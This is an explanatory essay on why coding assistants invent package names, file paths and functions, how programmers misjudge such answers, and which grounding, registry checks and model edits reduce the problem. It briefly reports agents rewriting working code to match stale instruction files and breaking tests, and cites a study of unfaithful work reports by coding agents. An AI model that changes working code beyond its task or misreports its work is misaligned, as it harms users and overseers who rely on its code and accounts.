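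A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. OpenAI points out that a small model can more easily recognize its limits. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can safely decline any question about the language, while one that has learned some must judge how likely its answer is to be right.

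The measure can reward a strong model for being too cautious and declining questions it could answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right, answers 12 wrongly and declines 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, although it has made no new mistake. In Artificial Analysis's overall index, the loss from the higher rate would slightly outweigh the gain from the extra right answer. Accuracy scores have the opposite flaw of encouraging models to guess when they shouldn't.

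Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in 2025 that users who expect an answer to everything would soon abandon a chatbot that declined 30% of their questions. That may be true of casual questions, but Google has since released models that decline nearly every question they would otherwise get wrong on the Artificial Analysis test. Software assistants also seem far from being too cautious, since the models that Dasu and colleagues tested almost never refused a solvable request.

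The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues compare an invented acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. In software, suppose the right path to Pellwire's retry delay saves a programmer five minutes and a wrong one wastes a minute. Then L is 0.2, and answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above about 17%, so the model should give its 30% guess. An install command is riskier, because a wrong name may belong to an attacker's package. If the harm from a wrong name is ten times the benefit of a right one, answering is worthwhile only above about 91%.

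A model usually lacks information about how serious a mistake would be, and programmers rarely say how confident it should be before answering, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Their three categories of right, wrong and declined also leave out a guess given with a warning that it may be wrong, such as a tentative suggestion to try `src/retry.py` first. A right-or-wrong test scores that reply the same as a flat statement that the delay is in that file.

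## Why readers believe the wrong answers

Programmers react differently to a tentative suggestion and a flat statement, even if a test scores them the same. A programmer who reads that the delay might be in `src/retry.py` will probably check, but one who reads that it is there may simply believe it. Most of the hallucinated answers that Dasu and colleagues collected were flat statements with no warning.

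### A right and a wrong answer

Suppose a programmer asks two models how to install a software project called Pellwire, how to set a five-second wait, and which file controls that wait. The first model has read the project's files, and the second has learned nothing about the project.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Install command | `pip install pwire-http` | `pip install pellwire` |
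| Line that loads the library | `import pwire` | `from pellwire import Client` |
| Five-second wait | `pwire.connect(policy=pwire.Policy(wait=5))` | `Client(max_retries=3, retry_delay=5)` |
| File | `src/net/policy.py` | `src/retry.py` |
| Added note | `wait` is in seconds. | `retry_delay` is in seconds and needs version 1.2 or later. |

A programmer who had never seen Pellwire would probably pick the wrong column because it uses one name throughout, while the right column uses two names, neither of them Pellwire. The right answer looks odd because Pellwire is unusual. The model bases the wrong answer on what is common in other libraries, and the programmer's sense of what looks right comes from the same libraries.

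The version number makes the wrong answer more convincing. People seldom make up such details, so a colleague who says an option needs version 1.2 has probably read the release notes. But a model can produce a version number as easily as any other text. The tone doesn't help readers spot the error either, since the right answer would probably come in the same even, helpful prose.

People also judge what a model knows by what they have seen it do. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* compares this to how we judge each other, as when we expect a friend who is fussy about grammar to be good at constructing sentences. A programmer who has had ten good answers about NumPy may also trust the model's answer about Pellwire, although the model was trained on far less text about Pellwire.

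### How well people judge a model's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each of the 301 participants, all in the United States, read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities.

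In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations as the models wrote them. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so people did only slightly better than chance. The models' probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached readers.

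On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions to get a spread of confidence levels, which left the models right on only 50% to 63% of them, probably less than people were used to. That would inflate the overconfidence but should not affect the AUROC much.

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in explanations of three lengths. The 179 participants were less confident in an answer when the model expressed doubt. Long explanations, with medians of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, were more convincing than short ones of 24 to 34 words, and those were more convincing than a bare nine-word statement. But readers of the long explanations were no better at picking out wrong answers (AUROC 0.54, against 0.57 for the bare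 statements). A paragraph on how Pellwire handles retries would probably make readers more likely to believe that `src/retry.py` exists without helping them judge whether it does.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This simulation reused existing ratings, so the result still needs testing with new readers. The filtering also did not improve the answers that people chose for themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, participants went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

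Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and the researchers told them not to look up the trivia answers. The results may therefore not apply to experts in their own field. But a programmer reading about an unfamiliar project is in much the same position as the participants, except that the programmer can look things up.

### Programmers reading generated code

Programmers can also misjudge answers that are code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 people who knew Python, two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with its documentation and an assertion, a line of code that checks the function's result and raises an error if the check fails. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions, and about half were wrong.

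The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took 97 seconds on average to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to catch the error. One function returned the items that two lists have in common. Its wrong assertion failed whenever the first list contained a shared item twice, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed a problem.

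Comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy, even when the comments were correct. Comments that left out part of what the assertion checked raised confidence from 3.99, the level with no comment, to 4.25. Accuracy was 54% with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, but the study found a statistically significant drop only relative to fully accurate comments. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who would do well.

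In a follow-up, ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud. The easier assertions tended to be those they could compare with the documentation point by point. When they relied partly or wholly on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. Finding a logical error is a different task from spotting an invented name, so the 51% figure doesn't apply to file paths. But these programmers had everything they needed on the screen, while someone reading an answer about Pellwire may have nothing to compare it with except more text from the same model.

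Evidence from working developers fits these results, though most of it is self-reported. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 at work. All but one of those surveyed said they had accepted AI-generated code that later proved to have a subtle bug. Most developers could probably say the same about code from colleagues, so the correlations are more informative. Developers who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported more of these bugs (rank correlation 0.66), and those who read carefully reported fewer (−0.53).

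One developer in the survey merged a change after only skimming it because the model had confidently summarized all the special cases it claimed to handle. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the developer wrote. Another participant had learned to distrust the model's choice of packages and sets up new projects by hand, because Claude "sometimes installs a version that doesn't even exist".

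Explanations, like tone, can lead readers to believe a wrong answer. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), twelve participants said they trusted suggestions from Google's Gemini because the explanations were informative.

Some programmers do doubt AI answers. Of the 61 students surveyed in *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), 39% trusted generated code to work, 39% distrusted it and none trusted it highly. The 14 students in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness* (2025) were evenly split over whether to trust ChatGPT, and one of the doubters complained that it sometimes suggested things that do not exist. But general suspicion is of limited use, because a reader who doubts every answer equally is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a reader who believes them all. Both have an AUROC of 0.5.

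Showing programmers how uncertain a model is could help them decide what to check, but the choice of signal matters. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting tokens by their probability did not change programmers' behavior, although cues that flag likely errors can draw attention to them. Token probability may also mislead programmers, since Rathnasuriya and Yang found that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, can make a model more certain of programs that fail.

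### The feature that Soundslice did not have

Soundslice is a music website whose scanner turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can edit and play back. Its co-founder Holovaty (2025) reports in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* that strange uploads began appearing in the scanner's error logs a few months before July 2025. They were screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a simple way of writing guitar music with keyboard characters.

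Holovaty was puzzled for weeks until he tried ChatGPT himself. It generated instructions to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it played, but Soundslice had never supported this kind of tablature.

The claim was easy to believe because it was close to the truth. Soundslice does take in written music and play it back, and a newcomer has no reason to expect it to accept one format but not another. Users discovered the problem only when they tried the feature, and it then looked like a fault in Soundslice. Holovaty complained that ChatGPT was making the company look bad.

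The company considered adding disclaimers but decided to build the importer, which had been near the bottom of Holovaty's list of software he expected to write that year. It also updated the text in its scanner to mention the new feature. The importer made ChatGPT's answer true, though the model had not changed. Holovaty was happy to add a useful tool but unsure whether a company should develop features in response to misinformation.

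The logs show that a "steady stream" of new users believed the answer enough to act on it, but they can't show how many other readers doubted it or checked Soundslice's website first.

### Invented flaws in curl

Convincing fabrications can also waste expert readers' time. curl is a widely used tool and library for transferring data over the internet. From 2019 until January 2026, the project paid people who reported genuine security flaws. Some people began asking language models to find flaws and sending in the results.

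In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, a blog post from January 2024, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg describes a report of a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data. The report was neat, detailed and in proper English, and it proposed a fix. Within 19 minutes, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the fault. He asked the reporter where it was, received more false details and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written the replies but could not be sure. He concluded that "better crap is worse" because a well-made false report takes longer to reject.

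A more elaborate report from May 2025, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), claimed that there was a flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. The report gave a version number, setup commands, a program to carry out the attack, and supposed output from a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. The output showed a crash in the function `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. The name follows convention closely. It begins with `ngtcp2`, a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3 connections, and the rest describes what the function would do.

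In *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, the slides for a talk, Stenberg (2026) lists the report's function, debugger session, crash and memory contents as inventions. In an account of the talk, *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) writes that Stenberg had thought the report looked legitimate and had "wasted far too much time" on it.

The report did contain a small clue in the identifiers `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`, which labeled a change to another program. Real identifiers of this kind look random, but the digits and letters in these run in order. A reader concentrating on a possible security flaw could easily miss that.

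Many of the people who sent such reports seem to have believed the model's answer. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg writes that a lot of them seem to think they are helping. He says in RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop* that these reports sound reasonable to someone who doesn't know the details, and that the function call often does not exist. Others may not have cared whether the flaw was real, since a report took almost no effort and the rewards went up to $10,000.

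Three or four members of curl's security team worked on each report, usually for about half an hour each but sometimes for as long as three hours, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. By early July 2025, about 20% of that year's submissions were what Stenberg calls AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The project stopped offering rewards on January 31, 2026, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced.

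curl has received almost no invented reports since the spring of 2026. It now receives more reports than before, nearly all prepared with AI, and most are accurate. The reports are still long and detailed, so polish was never good evidence for or against a real flaw.

### Does wrong code expose itself?

What readers believe matters because running the code does not always expose a wrong answer. Code that needs a missing package usually fails, but nearly a fifth of the hallucinations about nonexistent things that Dasu and colleagues collected were working code with a false claim attached.

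Running code may not expose false claims about it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study by Ferdowsi and colleagues in which a programmer relied on a comment in generated code that described behavior the code did not have. Computers ignore comments, so a false one does not cause an error when the program runs. Latif and colleagues also describe code that passed a quick demonstration but failed later, including a fix that silently disabled checks on user input.

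Some answers are read but never tested. Suppose a programmer asks whether Pellwire retries a request after a timeout, and the model wrongly replies that it does so three times by default. The programmer then has no reason to write retry code, so there is nothing to run that would expose the mistake. It may not show until a web service stops responding months later. A false file location can also go unnoticed if someone copies `src/retry.py` into a guide for colleagues without trying to open the file.

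The HTTP/3 report sent to curl contained a claim that anyone could have tested by running the program. The report also included debugger output, which made it look as if someone had already tested the claim.

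## Checking the project instead of remembering it

A model with tools can check names and file locations before it answers. Researchers call it grounding when a model ties its answer to something anyone can check, such as a project's files, its documentation or a registry.

Grounding lets the model read names instead of recalling them. The model still predicts one token at a time, but the project's text is now in its context and affects the probabilities. If that text includes the line `name = "pwire-http"`, the most likely continuation of `pip install` is a copy of that name, even though the model never learned it. The model's knowledge of common naming conventions also becomes more useful, because a guess such as "retry code is probably in `retry.py`" is unreliable as an answer but suggests a good search term.

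### An agent answers both questions

Suppose an agent has a copy of Pellwire's repository and can look things up on PyPI. It could find the install command and the file that sets the retry delay in five steps:

1. It lists the files. There is a `pyproject.toml` and a folder `src/net`, but no `src/retry.py`, which rules out the obvious answer.
2. It searches the files for `retry_delay` and finds nothing. It then searches for `retry` and finds matches in `src/net/client.py` and `src/net/policy.py`.
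3. It opens both files. The first only uses the delay. The second sets it, under the name `wait`.
4. It opens `pyproject.toml`, where Python projects usually record their install name, and reads `pwire-http`.
5. It looks up both names on PyPI. There is no `pellwire`, and the page for `pwire-http` links to Pellwire's repository.

An agent that stopped after the first search in step 2 might have concluded that Pellwire has no retry delay, when the project just uses a different name for it. Step 5 matters because a project can record a package name without publishing the package, and someone else may own that name. The link on PyPI isn't enough by itself either, since anyone can link to Pellwire's repository from their own package. The recorded name and the link together are much better evidence than either alone.

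### What agents get right after reading

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reading the code improves models' answers by giving four models 528 questions about ten well-known Python projects. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy, completeness and specificity. The average was 0.50 when the models had only the question and 0.86 when they could search and read the code with all comments and documentation removed. Restoring the documentation made almost no difference, because the researchers had chosen questions that could be answered from the code. On a separate set of 100 questions based on documentation, restoring it raised the average from 0.86 to 0.93.

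Without the files, the models answering those 100 questions scored between 3.5 and 4.1 out of 5 for specificity, which rewards naming particular files and functions, but only 2.4 to 3.3 for accuracy. They were therefore giving more detail than they could get right. With the code and documentation, their accuracy rose to between 4.5 and 4.8, so reading removed most of the errors but not all. The gain would probably be larger for a project like Pellwire, about which a model has little to remember.

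Agents that check the project made more errors in other tests. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agent on questions about whole repositories. One searched an index that groups passages of code by meaning, and answered 65.2% of the questions correctly. The other had a second agent list, search and open files, much as in the steps above, and send back a summary. It answered 46.2% correctly, and each correct answer cost more than twice as much.

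In the two-agent design, 41.8% of the failures occurred where one agent passed work to the other, and these usually ended in a fluent, confident wrong answer. The agent that writes the answer receives only a summary, so it can be wrong about a file that its helper read correctly. The comparison doesn't show that text search is worse than an index, because the two designs also differ in whether they use a helper.

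In real projects, agents often consult documentation, but rarely API references. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 coding sessions and found that agents read, searched or edited documentation in 57% of them. Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, in which developers tell agents how a project works, made up 35% of these interactions. Notes that agents had written for their own use made up 25%, and API references made up only 1.3%. The study covers only files in the repository, so it does not count any reference pages that agents read on the web.

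After a failed test, build or command, agents first read code in 31% of cases and documentation in 5%. That may be sensible, since the code shows what the project currently does. More worryingly, agents ran a test within three actions of consulting documentation only 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points in a session. Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent visibly checked code against documentation, though agents could have done so in reasoning that the logs don't include.

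### Which information helps most

*NovelAPIBench* separates the problem of finding information from the problem of using it. It collects new and changed functions from 21 Python libraries. Its main test uses the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with 1,670 tasks on 856 functions. The test includes only tasks that the model had failed three times without help, and varies the information about the right function in the prompt.

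| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Description of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| The function's source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Name, parameters and usage examples | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

Examples probably help most because a single line, such as `pwire.connect(policy=pwire.Policy(wait=5))`, shows the module, the function, the option and how they fit together. Five other models also did better with examples than with names and parameters. Adding the name and parameters to the examples raised the success rate from 61% to 71% for functions that had changed, but made almost no difference for entirely new ones. A list of parameters shows what has changed, which an example may not.

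The benchmark sorts failures into six kinds: choosing the wrong function or inventing one, importing it from the wrong place, writing invalid Python, passing wrong arguments, passing data of the wrong type or shape, and making a mistake in the surrounding code. Even when given all the information, the model failed 100 of a subset of 348 tasks. In 33 of these it chose the wrong function or avoided the right one, and in 37 the mistake was in the surrounding code.

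In practice, the model or a search tool has to find the right information first. When a search tool chose five passages from a collection covering many functions, the success rate with all types of information available fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Much of the drop came from searches that missed the right function. But even when the search found it, the model did about 6 points worse than when it received the information directly, perhaps because the other passages distracted it.

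Training can improve how a model uses such information. After training on other functions, the model solved up to 85% of the 348 tasks with the full information, but no more than 2.3% without it. It had learned to use documentation better but still knew almost nothing about the new functions.

### Checks that need no judgment

A program can look up every package name in a registry and every file path in a repository. These checks don't depend on how well a model reads the project or judges what it knows. Zhang and colleagues checked file paths this way while preparing their reference answers. If the model cited a file that did not exist, the software made the model try again.

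In a language such as Rust, the compiler rejects a call to a nonexistent function before the program runs. Python usually finds the error only when it reaches the faulty line, so a test has to run that line. The installed library must also be the version that the project uses, or an outdated call may pass. None of these checks shows whether an existing function matches the model's description of it.

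A stricter approach is to prevent the model from writing a nonexistent name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI. The system starts when the model writes `pip install` in a code block. At each step after that, it gives zero probability to any token that cannot lead to a listed name. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry. In tests on five small models, this reduced the rate of invented packages to zero.

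The system guarantees only that a package exists. Suppose a model is about to write `pip install pellwire`, and the only listed name beginning with `pel` is `pelican`, a tool for building websites. Once the model has written `pel`, the system forces it to finish with `pelican`. The command then installs a package unrelated to Pellwire, whereas `pip install pellwire` would have failed. The study did not measure how often the names were suitable. The system also does not constrain ordinary sentences, so a model could still recommend `pellwire` in its explanation. The current version does not cover files that list a project's packages.

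### Changing the weights instead

Developers can also try to correct the model itself. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces BOUND, a method that finds the five components of a model that most affect its preference for invented names over real ones. BOUND attaches small sets of extra weights to these components and trains the weights on 50 requests to make real names more likely and invented ones less likely, while trying to leave other behavior unchanged.

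The researchers tested BOUND on requests that had led each model to invent packages more than half the time. They compared it with a loop in which a program looks up the recommended packages, then the model tries again, up to five times, with a list of invalid names to avoid. The table also includes the PackMonitor study's results for ordinary fine-tuning, which retrains the model on examples without invented packages.

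| Method | Invented share of packages, before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PackMonitor | 3.3–8.4% → 0% | Answers take 7–28% longer |
| Fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder | 16.1% → 2.7% | HumanEval score falls from 72.6% to 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning, CodeLlama | 26.3% → 10.3% | HumanEval score falls from 18.3% to 4.3% |
| Registry lookup and retry | 44.6% → 29.4% | About 25 seconds per request, compared with 11 for BOUND |
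| BOUND, requests used for editing | 44.6% → 9.0% | Under two minutes of editing; HumanEval changes by −1.4 to +0.6 points |
| BOUND, new requests | 44.2% → 15.3% | Same |

The starting rates differ because the studies used different models and requests, so the rows are not a ranking. The lookup loop did poorly because a registry can show that a name is wrong without supplying the right one. Deleting every name that failed the lookup would remove all nonexistent packages, but it might also remove the whole answer.

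BOUND helped less when the task changed. The share of package names that were invented fell from 33% to 22% on requests for `pip install` commands, and only from 26% to 23% in generated code. Some of the other editing methods tested cut the share to zero, but only because the edited models had almost stopped naming packages.

The larger difference between the two approaches is how they handle new software. An edited model needs no outside list when it answers, but its weights do not change after editing, so they contain nothing about packages published later. A registry lookup finds those packages immediately. PackMonitor needs an updated list, which takes about four seconds to prepare for 700,000 names.

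### Where checking fails

An agent that can search may not do so. In the PyTorch tests by Cipollone and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used its search tool. The internal signals of unfamiliarity described earlier often fail to affect what a model does. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes memory as a substitute for reading. In its experiment, seven models had to update a project to work with a new version of the Python library Pydantic, in which everything in the API had been renamed so that memory was useless. In 66 of 70 attempts, the agents passed the same 24 of 79 tests, which suggests they tended to miss the same facts. Developers can rely less on the model's judgment about when to search by requiring a search before every answer about the project.

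The documentation an agent finds may be wrong. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects. They could not find about 5% of the paths, but many of those were not real mistakes, so they estimate the true error rate at 2.2%. The rate for README files, which usually introduce a project, was 3.5%. Developers eventually corrected 61% of the paths that had gone out of date, mostly in the same change that moved the code.

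A rate of 2.2% is low for a single path, but the projects averaged about 12 paths each. If errors were independent, about 24% of projects would have at least one error. Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may use which others. Such rules often describe a structure the team wants but doesn't yet have, and the code already broke 18% of them on the day they were written.

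Agents may follow an outdated instruction file even after reading the code that contradicts it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and the code used another, such as `print` instead of logging. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI changed working code to fit the file in a quarter of its runs, and 17 of those 20 rewrites broke tests that had passed before.

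Xu and Wu attribute this to the way agents receive the two sources. The file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models are trained to rank lower to protect against malicious text. The researchers then added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code where it disagrees with the documentation and to report each conflict. The agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and all the tests passed. Following the code would be wrong for a team that had written down a new convention before changing its old code, but reporting conflicts is useful either way.

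A model can also override correct documentation with what it remembers. In tests by Ashik and colleagues, models given only a short description of a change to a library ignored it in about a quarter of their answers. Of the programs that attempted the new usage, 42.6% ran. Full documentation raised that figure to 66.4%, and telling the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised it to about 74%. Even then, 195 answers ignored the change, and 16% of those used only the old function. Most of the 11 models were small and all had training cutoffs before 2024, so current models probably do better.

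Extra text can make an answer worse when the model already knows the right one. Jain and colleagues found that documentation helped GPT-4o with rare cloud functions, but a poor search tool could lower the share of valid calls to common functions by up to 39 percentage points. *SWE Context Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reuse material from related tasks, reports that letting agents retrieve this material freely often helped little and could hurt when it was irrelevant. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on code questions with the documentation (0.755) than without it (0.772), perhaps because it spent its limited steps reading pages that did not contain the answer.

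Sometimes the repository does not contain what the model is looking for. A search by meaning can still return the closest matches, and the model may mistake one of them for the right answer. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) has 427 cases, including 82 in which the right result is to find nothing, 32 of them because the agent is searching the wrong repository.

A name that appears in a package registry may still belong to the wrong package or a malicious one, since people have registered some of the names that models invent. Before installing an unfamiliar package, a programmer should check who publishes it and whether the project's own repository gives the same name.

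### Asking a model that has no tools

A user can do part of the agent's work by hand. For the install command, the user only needs to paste in Pellwire's `pyproject.toml`. For the retry delay, the user can start by pasting in a list of the project's files, since such a list greatly helped the models that Prathifkumar and colleagues tested on recent issues. The user can then open the file the model suggests and paste in the relevant part.

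The user should also say which version the project uses, although the version number alone made little difference in tests by Cipollone and colleagues. *NovelAPIBench* suggests adding a working example and the current list of parameters from that version's documentation.

The user can also ask where each claim comes from. *SWE-QA-Pro* used Claude Code to prepare reference answers and required file paths and line ranges as evidence. A line reference takes seconds to check if the user has pasted in the files. Without the files, the model may invent the reference along with the answer, as in the report sent to curl, so a source is useful only once the user has opened it.

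The wording of the question also matters. "How do I install the `pellwire` package?" assumes that the package exists. A safer version is "Does the Pellwire project have a Python package, and if so, what is its install name? Say if you don't know." The evidence for this is indirect. Dasu and colleagues found that models usually went along with requests that named a nonexistent package, and that they hallucinated less on requests phrased as quick questions than on those that sounded like approved work.

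Tests by Pęzik and colleagues showed that permission to say "I don't know" works much better with some models than with others. A "yes" from a model without tools is weak evidence that a package exists, because the model may give the same answer for a name it has never learned. The user can settle the question by looking up the name on PyPI and comparing it with the install instructions in Pellwire's repository.
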